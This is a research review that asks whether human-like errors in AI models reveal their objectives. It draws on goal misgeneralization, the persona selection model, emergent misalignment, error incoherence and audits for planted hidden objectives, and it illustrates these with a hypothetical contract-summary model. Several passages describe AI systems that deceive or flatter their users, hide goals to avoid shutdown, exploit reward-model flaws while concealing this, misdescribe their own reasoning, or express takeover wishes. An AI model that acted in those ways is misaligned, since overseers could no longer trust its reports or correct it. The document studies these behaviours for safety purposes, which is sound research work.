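The main reply to the argument is that strange errors also drive people away from accurate systems. Dreyfuss and Raux interpret the Dewey result this way. Dewey always displays the closest match by its own measure, so an answer that looks unreasonable to a human is not evidence that Dewey is worse than other chatbots. Users rated most of its answers highly useful. On this reading, the parents who turned away after the baby-food reply gave up a good source of advice.

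People can overreact to ordinary errors too. In 2015, Dietvorst and colleagues reported that people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes tended to prefer a human forecaster, even a less accurate one, a tendency known as algorithm aversion. Erlei, Sharma and Gadiraju (2024), in *Understanding Choice Independence and Error Types in Human-AI Collaboration*, note that it has reappeared in many settings, although people sometimes prefer algorithms for tasks they regard as objective. The aversion may arise because people expect automation to be flawless. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* suggests that this expectation may explain why people often underestimate the reliability of imperfect systems.

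Overreacting to a strange error can do a lot of harm. Suppose the contract model gets 4 per cent of its summaries wrong, and paralegals who write their own get 8 per cent wrong. A firm that drops the model because it invented one guarantor doubles its error rate. If the firm keeps the model and its reviewers catch half of the errors, 2 per cent of summaries go out wrong.

Errors in one kind of work can also change how much people rely on a system for another. Erlei and colleagues had 611 people play a farmer who predicts how much water two invented crops need. Participants received a simple rule for one crop but had to work out the other for themselves. They could delegate either prediction to an AI. When the AI made systematic errors on the harder crop, people also delegated the easier one less, although the AI's predictions for it were the best available. But when the AI made systematic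 errors on the easier crop, they tended to delegate the harder one more.

The increase in delegation conflicts with Madhavan and colleagues' finding that errors on easy cases made people doubt an aid on difficult ones. The tasks may explain the difference, since Madhavan's participants did a single task with easy and difficult cases, while Erlei's did two separate tasks. An overseer has to ask whether the errors share a cause. If the crops are unrelated, a bad forecast for one is no reason to distrust the forecast for the other. An invented guarantor is a good reason to check the other parties in the lease and the other leases, but a weaker reason to doubt the model's arithmetic.

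Explaining an error can reduce overreaction to it, but may also reduce vigilance. *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* cites a 2003 study by Dzindolet and colleagues, who found that people quickly lost trust in a decision aid after seeing it err, and that explaining why the errors occurred increased their trust and reliance. The increase helps if the aid is better than its users think. An explanation such as "the model sometimes fills in details from standard leases" should lead reviewers to check those details, not just reassure them about the model.

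### Removing the strange errors

An experiment testing the whole argument would have to make a model more human-like and then measure how closely people checked it. None of the experiments described so far did both. Dreyfuss and Raux's comparison of "Morgan" with a "black box" changed how the AI appeared and measured whether people adopted it. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues built aids that made either human-like or non-human-like errors and measured whether people accepted their advice.

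Removing strange errors could increase trust in a system without making its answers more useful. Suppose Dewey's developers penalised unreasonable replies, and it learned to answer the car-seat question with installation advice instead of baby food. The new reply would be just as useless to that parent, but the Dewey experiment suggests that more people would want to keep using the system. The developers could instead make Dewey admit more often that it has no answer, which it already does when no prepared question matches well enough. Both changes would remove the baby-food reply, but the second would also remove some of the plausible wrong answers.

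Whether a difference survives training depends on the method. Wolff and colleagues' blurring made a vision model's errors more human-like without changing anything inside the model. Muttenthaler and colleagues' retraining on human similarity judgements seems to have corrected at least some of what made the models different.

Wen and colleagues came closest to measuring the effect on checking. Their training made familiar programming slips rarer, and reviewers then approved more of the incorrect programs. But the training rewarded the model for programs that passed simple tests, not for making human-like errors, and the later criticism of the code applies here too.

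A better experiment would start with a model that has a known flaw. Researchers could train it to fill in missing details from standard leases when it summarizes a lease, so that it sometimes invents a guarantor and sometimes gives the usual thirty-day notice period when the lease says fourteen. They would then train a copy to stop inventing guarantors and make familiar errors instead, so that both versions got the same number of summaries wrong. Tests on leases with unusual terms would confirm that the copy still had the flaw.

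One group of reviewers would work with the original for several weeks and another with the copy. Both would then review the same final batch, seeded with wrong notice periods. If the final batches differed, the researchers couldn't tell whether one group had become more careful or had easier errors to find. They would record how often reviewers opened the lease, how long they spent on it, how many seeded errors they caught and how many correct summaries they queried.

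The experiment would need about 70 reviewers in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 60 to 70 per cent, assuming each reviewer sees ten seeded errors and reviewers differ moderately in skill. The warning would have worked if the group that had seen invented guarantors opened more leases and caught more wrong notice periods. If that group queried more summaries without catching more errors, the strange failures would have made reviewers suspicious without helping them.

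A third group could use the retrained copy after reading a one-sentence warning that the model sometimes fills in details from standard leases. If these reviewers caught as many errors as the reviewers who had seen the invented guarantors, a developer could safely remove the strange errors as long as it told overseers about the flaw those errors had revealed.

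## What human-like behaviour can show about objectives

Human-like behaviour is evidence about a model's objective only if some objectives make that behaviour more likely than others do. A lawyer may know that the contract model sometimes fills in details from standard leases without knowing whether its objective is accuracy or client approval.

### Objectives that fit the same behaviour

Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning try to infer an agent's objective from its actions. In ordinary reinforcement learning, developers write a reward function, which gives each outcome a number, and the agent learns to collect as much reward as possible. In the inverse problem, researchers start with the actions and look for a reward function that would make them the best choice. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, pointed out that many reward functions make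 the same actions optimal. If every outcome earns zero, for instance, any behaviour is optimal. They suggested choosing the function under which the observed behaviour outscores the alternatives by the widest margin, but that function is not guaranteed to be the agent's real objective.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of an agent trained to navigate mazes, with a reward for reaching a door. In every training maze, the doors are the only red objects.

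| What the agent reaches | Reward for doors | Reward for red things |
|---|---|---|
| Red door | 1 | 1 |
| Blue door | 1 | 0 |
| Red object that is not a door | 0 | 1 |

Only the first row occurs in training, so an agent that heads for red things does as well there as one that heads for doors. Watching the agent in a single maze with a blue door and a red object could reveal which it heads for, but watching it solve more training mazes would not.

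Hubinger and colleagues made the general argument that success in training cannot guarantee the intended objective. Developers choose the criterion by which training selects a model, but they don't directly choose the resulting model's objective. If the model searches for actions that score highly on an objective of its own, that objective may match the developers' on past data but differ on future data. They compare this to evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes but produced people who sometimes decide not to have children.

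They also distinguish the objective a system uses internally from the one an observer would infer from its behaviour. An observer can assign the second kind to anything, even a bottle cap, which behaves exactly as if its objective were to behave like a bottle cap. So when a lawyer describes the contract model as aiming for accuracy, the description may predict its summaries well even if nothing inside the model represents accuracy.

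Watching an agent pursue the same reward in different environments can remove some of the ambiguity about what that reward is. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch showed this for a class of problems in which the agent's choices are partly random and the environments differ enough. But their result assumes that the observer knows how the agent turns rewards into actions.

### When the agent may also be making mistakes

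An agent that walks past a blue door may be looking for red things, or it may be looking for doors and fail to recognise a blue one. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that this problem has no purely observational solution. They treat behaviour as the product of two unknowns:

behaviour = planner(reward function)

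The planner is whatever turns a reward function into actions, including the agent's skills, biases and mistakes. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. So an observer who knew what the agent would do in every possible situation still could not rule out any reward function.

Suppose the contract model always writes accurate summaries. At least three accounts fit:

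- Its objective is accuracy, and it is good at achieving it.
- Its objective is inaccuracy, and it always chooses the action that serves this objective worst.
- It is indifferent to every outcome and would write the same summaries whatever the reward.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest account would not lead to a sensible one. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function together. Reversing both adds almost nothing to the program, so the second account is about as simple as the first. The third is close to the simplest possible, because it needs little more than a description of the behaviour. They argue that a sensible account of a real person is longer, because it has to specify how strong each bias is and when it applies. That last claim is argued informally, and the whole result depends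 on using a reasonable programming language.

Armstrong and Mindermann studied machines that try to infer what people want, but the mathematics applies to any agent. They conclude that people can read one another's preferences because people share assumptions about what counts as roughly rational behaviour. If a paralegal leaves a ruinous termination clause out of a summary at the end of a long day, the supervisor assumes that the paralegal meant to include it. The same omission by the model would be a mistake if its objective were accuracy, but a success if it were approval.

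Human-like failures could make the model's objective easier to infer. If its errors had the same causes as a paralegal's, the supervisor's assumptions about slips would be right for the model too. But this only works if the causes are alike, not just the clauses it fails on or the wrong answers it gives.

### Agents that learned the wrong goal

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reported the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization, using simple video games. The researchers trained agents on thousands of varied levels with a correct reward, then changed one feature that had stayed fixed during training.

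| Rewarded in training | Fixed in training | Changed at test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a coin | Coin at the right-hand end | Coin in a random place | Ran to the end, often past the coin |
| Reaching a piece of cheese | Cheese in the top right corner | Cheese in a random place | Went to the corner |
| Reaching a yellow line | Only the line was yellow | A red line and a yellow gem | Chose the gem 89 per cent of the time |
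| Opening chests with keys | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Tended to collect every key before opening the last chests |

The coin game CoinRun shows why competence is no reassurance about an agent's objective. After training, the agent went on jumping over obstacles and avoiding enemies as skilfully as before. Anyone watching it on the training levels would have said it was collecting coins, as a human player would have been. Its mistakes on those levels, such as dying or getting stuck, came from limited skill and gave no clue that it was ignoring the coin.

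An agent's success rate can also be misleading about its objective. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard trained agent got the randomly placed coin on 59 per cent of levels, while a baseline agent got it on 55.5 per cent. The trained agent ran straight past coins that were not in its way, so its small advantage may have come from avoiding monsters and lava rather than from looking for the coin.

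Langosco and colleagues found that the agent had learned the wrong goal, but that goal could have been either to move right or to reach the wall at the end of the level. To find out which, they built levels with a wall that the agent could pass through. The agent reached the wall 114 times and kept going right every time. Yet the part of the network that estimates future reward gave its highest values to positions just before the wall. So the agent was not acting on its own network's estimate of what was valuable. An overseer who had looked inside the network and taken that estimate for the objective would have predicted the wrong behaviour.

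When just 2 per cent of the training levels had randomly placed coins, the agent was much more likely to go for the coin at test. In the cheese maze, however, the agent kept using location as a guide until the cheese could be anywhere within quite a large region near the corner.

In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) extended the idea beyond reinforcement learning, with examples that include a language model. Their definition requires that the system can still do the intended task in the new situation but behaves in a way that fits some other goal. One of their agents had to visit coloured spheres in the right order and trained alongside an expert that knew the order. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed the partner and accumulated penalties, although it could observe each one. When they instead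 turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck. An agent that does nothing earns about zero, so in this case competently following the wrong partner was more harmful than getting stuck.

In another of their games, the agent earned points for apples and could pick up shields against monsters. It trained in 25-step episodes, and monsters were nearly always around. In 200-step tests, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields when it could have been collecting apples. By destroying the monsters, the agent had put itself in a situation that its training had barely covered. Something similar could happen at the firm if lawyers read every summary during a trial and then stop because the results are good. The model would then be in a situation that the trial did not cover.

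These experiments show that goal misgeneralization can happen but not how often, because researchers designed many of the examples to produce it, as Shah and colleagues acknowledge. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024) explores a possible safeguard in CoinRun, in which the agent asks an expert for help in unfamiliar situations. For contracts, this would depend on the model treating the situation as unfamiliar, which it might not do because a lease with an unwelcome clause looks much like any other lease.

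### What repeated good behaviour adds

Bayes' rule gives the weight that a piece of behaviour should have. For two possible objectives, accuracy and approval:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the behaviour if the objective is accuracy / chance if it is approval)

Suppose the lawyer starts with even odds, or 1, and the model correctly summarises a routine lease that the client is happy with. This is equally likely under both objectives, so the ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 1, even after a thousand such leases. A familiar mistake, such as a dropped "not", also leaves the odds unchanged if it is equally likely under both objectives. The lawyer may grow more confident that they know the model, but they have learned nothing about which of the two objectives it has.

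The lawyer tests the model on the earlier case of the eager client and the ruinous termination clause. Suppose a model directed at accuracy would give the clause due prominence 95 per cent of the time, and a model directed at approval 50 per cent of the time. If the model gives the clause due prominence, the odds that it is directed at accuracy rather than approval rise by a factor of 0.95 / 0.50, or 1.9.

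| Results of independent tests | Odds of accuracy against approval | Probability of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A thousand routine leases | 1 | 50% |
| One test passed | 1.9 | 66% |
| Five tests passed | 24.8 | 96% |
| Four tests passed and one failed | 1.3 | 57% |

Five well-chosen contracts therefore provide more evidence than any number of routine ones. A failure is stronger evidence than a pass, because it multiplies the odds by 0.05 / 0.50, or a tenth.

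The 96 per cent figure holds only if the tests are independent. If the five contracts were copies of one template with the names changed, and the model treated them all alike, they would count as a single test and the probability would be 66 per cent.

It also depends on there being only two candidate objectives. Suppose the model's objective might instead be to satisfy whoever checks the summary. A lawyer who checks it against the contract will be satisfied only if it is accurate, so a model with this objective also passes 95 per cent of the time. If all three objectives start out equally likely, five passes reduce the probability of the client-approval objective to about 2 per cent and raise the other two to about 49 per cent each. To tell those two apart, the lawyer would need contracts that the model had no reason to expect anyone to check.

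Shah and colleagues describe the extreme case, a hypothetical system that has an undesired goal and knows that people may shut it down if it acts badly. It would behave exactly like the intended system throughout training, and any test it recognised as a test would have a ratio of 1.

### Why likeness might still be evidence

Training is more likely to produce some objectives than others, so there is evidence about a model's objective even before any tests. The strongest argument for trusting human-like behaviour starts from that evidence.

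Language models begin by learning to predict huge amounts of human writing. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (Carlsmith, 2025) points out that they need to grasp concepts such as honesty and helpfulness early, before developers train them to behave in particular ways. Later training can easily use a concept the model already has. It would have to build an alien substitute from scratch, and that substitute would have to match the human concept in every training case, including the awkward ones. On this view, evolution is a poor comparison for training, because it could not direct people's motives at genetic fitness when people had no concept of genetic fitness until recently.

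Human-like errors could strengthen this case. Suppose lawyers generally accept a summary that rounds a price of $9,950 to $10,000. If a model with the human concept of accuracy would round such a price 60 per cent of the time, and a model with a non-human substitute would do so 30 per cent of the time, one rounded price doubles the odds that the model has the human concept rather than the substitute. Borderline cases and small lapses are informative because a substitute that matched people only on clear cases would have no particular reason to match them on these.

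Carlsmith adds that researchers have often found human-interpretable representations inside models, though he accepts that researchers are more likely to notice those. He also notes that fairly basic training has produced good behaviour that extends reasonably well to new situations. He complains that some people treat every strange episode as evidence that models are hard to align, but don't treat the lack of more such episodes as evidence that alignment is easy. Bayes' rule supports him, because if seeing such an episode would lower the odds that alignment is easy, not seeing one must raise them, though perhaps by very little.

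Simplicity can also favour the wrong objective. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn substitute goals that are simpler than the intended one or rewarded more often, and running right was apparently easier to learn than finding the coin. For the contract model, approval might be the easier objective to learn, because every client can rate a summary immediately, while an error in it may go unnoticed for years.

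People also seek approval, and many employees tell clients what they want to hear. The argument from shared data is a reason to doubt that the model has a bizarre objective, but it does little to show whether the model aims for accuracy or approval, which is the distinction the firm cares about.

### Predicting people without being like them

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that human-like behaviour does not imply human-like aims. In *Won’t LLMs be like the humans in the data they’re trained on?*, a supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they imagine an excellent actress who learns to predict each drunk in a bar individually. She may learn to play any of them convincingly, but she does not become drunk. If she did, her predictions would get worse, since she might confuse one drunk with another. A process that kept adjusting her brain to improve her predictions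 would therefore steer away from drunkenness.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a language model learns to predict many different people, which is a different task from being one of them. People often predict others by imagining themselves in their place, which works because human brains share a basic structure. A language model starts without that structure, so it has no reason to take the same shortcut. When a model produces kind or noble words, Yudkowsky and Soares regard them as a performance by something unknown and not very human-like.

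The same reasoning applies to mistakes. A model that has learned how tired paralegals write could drop a "not" where a tired paralegal would, even if it had no trouble reading the clause. Its error would match the human one in place and content, but would reveal only what the model predicts about people.

The actress analogy is weaker for objectives than for drunkenness. Being drunk makes the actress worse at her job, but aiming at accuracy would not obviously make a model worse at predicting text, so training pressure against drunkenness is no evidence of pressure against aiming at accuracy. Yudkowsky and Soares make a stronger point when they say that anyone who claims the performer comes to resemble the part needs a further argument. The argument from readily available concepts is an attempt to supply one. Collecting more human-like text from the model cannot settle the matter, since both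 sides expect plenty of it.

For an overseer, the difference matters in practice where the performance might stop. An actress who played an honest clerk in every situation would do the firm no harm, whatever she was like in private, but the risk is that a situation will arise in which the role no longer determines what she does.

### How human-like a safe model has to be

Carlsmith, who was about to join the AI company Anthropic when he published his essay, thinks it plausible that AI systems have alien motives but denies that this alone makes them catastrophic. He accepts that an extremely powerful system would produce a terrible result if it reshaped the world to suit slightly wrong values. But he thinks developers should instead aim for systems that follow instructions without resisting shutdown, seizing power or otherwise escaping control.

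The motives that matter most for this apply to actions, not to distant outcomes. A system that refuses to lie checks whether each possible action involves lying and rejects those that do. Carlsmith compares this to recognising a cat in an unfamiliar photograph. An image classifier can recognise cats reliably enough even if its concept of a cat differs somewhat from ours. Producing the most cat-like image possible is a harder test of that concept, because searching for such an image will find and exaggerate any flaw in it.

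He imagines two systems, one motivated by honesty and the other by "schmonesty", a concept that produces honest behaviour throughout training but differs from honesty in some cases. The second system can be as safe as the first if the differences never matter in the situations it meets. Two honest people may also disagree about odd hypothetical cases, but we don't conclude from this that one of them will lie at work. A contract model's notion of accuracy might fail for bilingual documents, which would be harmless at a firm that handles only English ones.

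This argument establishes that an alien motive can be safe, but an overseer can't use it to tell whether a particular one is. Carlsmith grants that alien motives are harder to predict in new situations, so human-likeness still gives some reason for confidence. He also grants that a system pursuing an ambitious long-term goal will tend to find ways around its restrictions, even if those restrictions are perfectly human. He thinks relying on smarter-than-human systems with strange motives is extremely dangerous and wants researchers to look for alternatives.

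A human-like objective can be unsafe too. People lie, conceal their mistakes and seek power. Carlsmith observes that they also generally resist being killed or brainwashed, the human equivalents of shutting a system down or changing its values. A model that resembled people in this respect would be harder to correct than an alien one indifferent to correction. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, which considers building future AI on the model of the human brain, argues that such systems would need good social motives in particular, and that writing code to produce them is an unsolved problem.

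Knowing how people misbehave does at least suggest what to test. A supervisor who suspects a paralegal of hiding mistakes might plant an error in the paralegal's finished work and see whether the paralegal reports it after finding it. The firm can test the contract model in the same way, by giving it a summary with a wrong notice period, presented as its own earlier work, and asking it to draft a cheerful covering letter to the client. A model directed at accuracy should mention the error more often than one directed at approval, so the result would give some evidence of the model's objective that summarising another routine lease could not.

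## Evidence on whether language models have human-like objectives

Researchers have proposed three accounts of what drives a language model's behaviour. On the character account, the model has learned to play a human-like character whose traits carry over to new situations. On the hidden-objective account, a different objective drives the model's behaviour, and the model plays the character only while doing so serves that objective. On the incoherence account, many of the model's failures don't serve any stable objective.

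Suppose the contract model plays down a ruinous termination clause. The accounts lead to different expectations about what it will do next.

| | If the firm runs the same contract again | In unfamiliar situations |
|---|---|---|
| Character | It usually plays the clause down, as a clerk eager to please would | It flatters people in other work too |
| Hidden objective | It plays the clause down whenever that serves the objective | It stays in character until dropping the character serves the objective better |
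| Incoherence | It plays the clause down in some runs and not in others | It fails in ways that add up to no single aim |

One model could fit more than one account if, for instance, it played a consistent character in short tasks but became incoherent in long ones.

### A character learned from human writing

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) describe the character account in detail in *The Persona Selection Model*, though they don't claim the idea is new. They work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. They start from the fact that a language model first learns to predict text, and that predicting text about people requires some understanding of what those people want. In one of their examples, Linda asks a former colleague to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. To continue the story, the model has to predict what he is likely to do.

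Developers then train the model on dialogues between a user and an "Assistant". Marks and colleagues argue that this mostly determines what sort of character the Assistant is, and that the model builds this character from ones it could already simulate. To predict a training example's effect, they ask what sort of person would give that answer to that question, and they expect training on it to make the Assistant more like that person.

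Some evidence that language models have human-like objectives comes from their internal activity. Marks and colleagues cite Lu and colleagues (2025), who found a pattern of activity that separates the Assistant from other characters. The same pattern existed before the models had any training as assistants, when it seemed to represent helpful, professional people. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* describes similar patterns that control particular traits, including one that makes a model more sycophantic when strengthened.

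These findings are strong evidence against the idea that training builds an assistant from nothing, but much weaker evidence against a hidden objective, because a model with its own aims would need the same knowledge of characters to play the assistant. Marks and colleagues add that the evidence for their account could look stronger than it is if patterns left over from human text are easier for researchers to interpret than new ones.

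Some of the characters a model plays may not be human. When the researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with words about hiding a secret goal, the model continued that its goal was making paperclips, a stock example in stories about AI takeover. Marks and colleagues think it very unlikely that training had encouraged this goal. They think the model picked a plausible secret for an AI character. The forum post *A Case for Model Persona Research* similarly says that the relevant characters may be partly specific to AI, but that their traits are likely to go together in ways researchers can study. If so, knowing a model's character might help an overseer predict its behavior well, though the predictions might be poor if the overseer assumes the character is an ordinary person.

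### Narrow training that changes character broadly

The most striking support for the character account is emergent misalignment. Marks and colleagues describe an experiment in which Betley and colleagues (2025) trained language models to write insecure code in answer to simple programming requests. The models then expressed a wish to harm people or take over the world in conversations unrelated to programming. In a milder case, training a model to use archaic bird names led it to state that the United States has 38 states, the number it had in the 1880s.

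On the character account, training a model on a behaviour also teaches it other traits that are likely in a person who behaves that way. Someone who slips security holes into a customer's program is more likely than most people to be malicious, and someone who uses old bird names is more likely to live in the nineteenth century.

A variation on the experiment tests this explanation. Researchers kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user explicitly asked for it. The models learned to write the same code without becoming broadly misaligned. If the code itself had caused the misalignment, changing the requests should have made little difference. Marks and colleagues compare the two cases to praising a child for bullying and praising a child for playing a bully in the school play.

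Wang and colleagues (2025) studied the internal features of versions of GPT-4o that had become misaligned in this way. The feature that controlled the misalignment most strongly was also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Turning the feature up increased the misaligned behaviour, and turning it down suppressed it. The training seems to have strengthened a type of character the model had already learned.

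The change is less uniform than a switch from one character to another would suggest. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that narrow training caused broad misalignment but affected some questions much more than others. They could partly predict how well aligned a model's answers to a question would be after the training, using only its internal activity on that question beforehand. They also tried different learning schedules, but found no strong example of a model that learned the narrow task equally well and stayed better aligned elsewhere.

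For these models, the results are strong evidence against the incoherence account, since a small change in training shifted behaviour in the same direction across unrelated subjects. They only slightly favour the character account over a hidden objective, because a model with a hidden objective that played whatever role its training suggested would also have started acting like a villain.

The contract firm could still use the finding. If training on client ratings has given the model a flatterer's character, the flattery should also appear in work that is easier to check, such as comments on a badly drafted letter. Flattery in those comments would be a good reason to distrust the summaries. Its absence would be weaker evidence that the summaries can be trusted, because Zhang and colleagues' results show that a change of character can affect some tasks and not others.

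### Strange mistakes from a human-like character

The invented guarantor looks like evidence against a human-like character. Marks and colleagues discuss similar cases. Models capable of advanced mathematics have said that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed the equation in its reasoning, answered that it was incorrect, then apologised and said it was correct.

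Marks and colleagues explain bizarre model errors by distinguishing the Assistant, a character, from the underlying model that writes it. If a character in a novel says that water boils at 50°C, the author may have meant the character to be wrong or may not know the boiling point, but is trying to write a believable person in either case. Marks and colleagues think that in most bizarre errors, the Assistant has human-like intentions that the underlying model fails to carry out.

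If they are right, whether a model's errors look human is weak evidence of whether its objective is human-like. A model playing a scrupulous clerk could still invent a guarantor because it handles long documents badly. But this explanation also makes the character account harder to test. If researchers can attribute human-like errors to the character and alien ones to the model, no error counts against the account. The account would be more convincing if researchers used known limits on the model's abilities to predict the strange errors in advance.

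### Whether something else directs the character

Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is, and they leave open whether a model might have aims of its own, separate from those of the Assistant character. At one end of the range they describe, the model is an alien actor that plays the Assistant for its own reasons and could stop. At the other, it is like a computer's operating system, which runs the character but has no aims of its own.

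An intermediate possibility is that a simple mechanism chooses which character the model plays. Suppose a model can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Its developers train it to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play an Alice who lies, or to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Bob honestly doesn't know about them, so the user would get a false impression without any character lying.

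Similarly, training the contract model on client ratings might teach it to play a careful clerk for cautious clients and a cheerful salesman for eager ones. Neither character would have to aim at approval, because the model would get it by matching the character to the client. An overseer who tested the careful clerk for honesty would find nothing wrong.

In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed preferences even when it was writing the user's text rather than the Assistant's. Researchers gave it an unfinished message from a user who was about to flip a coin. Heads meant the task would be a probability problem about dice, which the model prefers, and tails meant it would be writing a program to poison a city's water supply. Asked only to continue the user's text, the model wrote "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. Across 50 versions of the test, it consistently gave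 more weight to the outcome it preferred, whereas the same model before its training as an assistant usually gave the two outcomes nearly equal weight.

A pure simulator of text should have had no preference about how the coin landed. The result is therefore evidence against the strictest form of the operating-system view, but it doesn't show an alien objective, because the preference was the Assistant's own. Marks and colleagues suggest that the character's traits may carry over into everything the model writes. They think such observations do little to distinguish between the possibilities.

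They also report that Claude usually behaves like an ordinary text predictor outside a dialogue. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 continued a bare request for a poem about cats as if the request were part of a programming file. They treat this as evidence against the view that a coherent agent lies behind the character. The evidence is fairly weak, because an agent waiting for an opportunity would have no reason to reveal itself in response to such a request.

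Goal-directed behaviour does not require a human-like character, since programs have learned superhuman chess and Go from rewards alone, without any human games to imitate. Marks and colleagues expect that much heavier training on rewards would give language models more opportunity to develop such behaviour without a human-like character too. Their impression, which they have not tested by measurement, is that their account did not become a worse guide during 2025, even though this training grew substantially.

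### Explanations that do not match the process

If the firm asked the model what it is aiming for, the answer would be poor evidence, because a model can misdescribe its own processing. In the earlier example, which Anthropic's researchers traced in 2025, Claude said it had carried the one when adding 36 and 59, but it had used a different method.

Claude did not add the numbers by carrying, but it was not necessarily lying when it said it did. Human writing is full of explanations of carrying, so a model that has learned to explain sums as people do will give that explanation, whatever method it has learned for calculating them.

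Other cases are more obvious. Marks and colleagues mention a Claude model that ran a vending machine business and told a customer it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. OpenAI's o3 has described running code on its own MacBook Pro. The claim about the blazer is unlikely to fool anyone, but the account of carrying the one is easier to believe because it matches the method taught in schools.

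The arithmetic result doesn't help to choose between the character account and a hidden objective, because it fits both equally well. On the character account, the Assistant would naturally explain a sum as a person does. The result concerns a sum, not a motive, and it doesn't show that models' explanations are usually wrong. But a model that plays down a termination clause in a summary could similarly justify this with a lawyer's reason, even though that reason had no part in producing the summary.

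### Failures with no stable objective

The incoherence account concerns how consistent failures are. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, test it by running a model many times on the same question and splitting its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

A model's error across repeated runs consists of bias, which remains when the runs are averaged, and variance, which comes from differences between runs. Error-incoherence is the variance as a share of the total error, so it is 0 if a model always makes the same mistakes and close to 1 if its mistakes rarely repeat.

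Suppose two models state who bears the loss under each of 100 contracts, with only two possible answers for each. One model gets the same 10 contracts wrong in every run, while the other gets each contract wrong in one run out of ten, so both are wrong 10 per cent of the time. When error is measured as squared error, a contract that a model gets wrong with probability e adds e² to the bias term and e(1 − e) to the variance.

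| | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence | Error after averaging ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same 10 contracts wrong every time | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Each contract wrong one time in ten | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.9 | 0.019 |

Asking the same question many times, as Schneier and Sanders suggest, would therefore remove most of the second model's errors but none of the first model's.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, usually with at least 30 runs per question. The tasks included answering science and general-knowledge questions, fixing real software, and answering questions about what an AI would do in situations such as being shut down. In every setting, error-incoherence was higher when the models reasoned longer or took more actions.

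Harder questions take more reasoning, so difficulty might explain this. To check, the researchers split the runs on each question into a longer and a shorter half. The longer runs were more incoherent, even though the two halves were about equally accurate.

Greater capability did not reliably make errors more consistent. In the Qwen3 family, larger models made fewer errors overall, and their remaining errors were more consistent on easy questions. On the hardest questions, their errors tended to be less consistent, although that trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small models to imitate a mathematical routine that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curve. As the models grew, bias fell faster than variance. The researchers interpret this as the models learning the right objective sooner than they learn to pursue it steadily over many steps.

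"The Hot Mess of AI" concludes that when advanced systems fail at complex tasks, the failures are likely to resemble industrial accidents more than the pursuit of a wrong goal. Its results are fairly good evidence of incoherence on hard questions with a clear right answer. Claude Sonnet 4 also gave a different answer in almost every run to one question about being disconnected, which is modest evidence against a fixed objective of avoiding shutdown, at least in that model.

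The measure is less informative about objectives than it first appears, because a model can show bias without having an objective and variance while pursuing one. A model that misreads every double negative in the same way makes a consistent error, but the error serves no objective. If a model whose objective was approval played down the termination clause in half of its runs, half of its error on that clause would count as variance, although its objective never changed. Its summaries would also vary if it softened a different unwelcome term each time to serve that same objective.

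Hägele and colleagues qualify their conclusion because they believe the models in their tasks had been trained towards roughly the right objective. They worry that if developers reward the wrong thing, that mistake will account for most of the error as models improve, because more capable models will more accurately and steadily pursue what they were rewarded for. A contract model trained on ratings from clients who never open the contract would be such a case. The experiments also used models from 2025, which are less capable than current ones.

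Finding that a model is incoherent, with no steady aim, would not show an overseer that it is unlike people either. Hägele and colleagues include a survey in which one group ranked the intelligence of various AI models, animals, famous people and organisations, and other groups ranked their coherence. Entries ranked as more intelligent, including the human ones, tended to be ranked as less coherent. These rankings are only impressions.

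### Audits for a planted objective

Researchers can test how well investigators find a hidden objective by planting one. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes an exercise in which one team trained a model to have a particular objective and four other teams investigated the model without knowing what the objective was. The objective was to do whatever the model believed reward models would rate highly, even when it knew the ratings were flawed. Reward models are automatic raters that developers train on human judgements and then use to train language models.

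Researchers first taught a model about errors that raters make, then trained it to exploit some of them. The model went on to exploit other errors that it had never been rewarded for exploiting. So a model can acquire a general objective from a few examples, which is evidence against the view that models are too incoherent to have one.

Three of the four teams found the model's hidden objective, according to the researchers' summary of *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. With only four teams, the result is compatible with a true success rate from about 20 to 99 per cent. If the rate is three in four and auditors never raise a false alarm, an audit that finds nothing should lower the probability that a model has a hidden objective from 20 per cent to about 6 per cent. The exercise could not measure false alarms, because the only model in it had a hidden objective.

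Outsiders can now repeat the test on a similar model, which Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues released in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (2025). The model exploits the raters' errors and conceals that it does so. A January 2026 entry on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* reports that its pre-release audits can catch a model trained to sabotage the company openly, though a model that hid its intentions would be a harder test.

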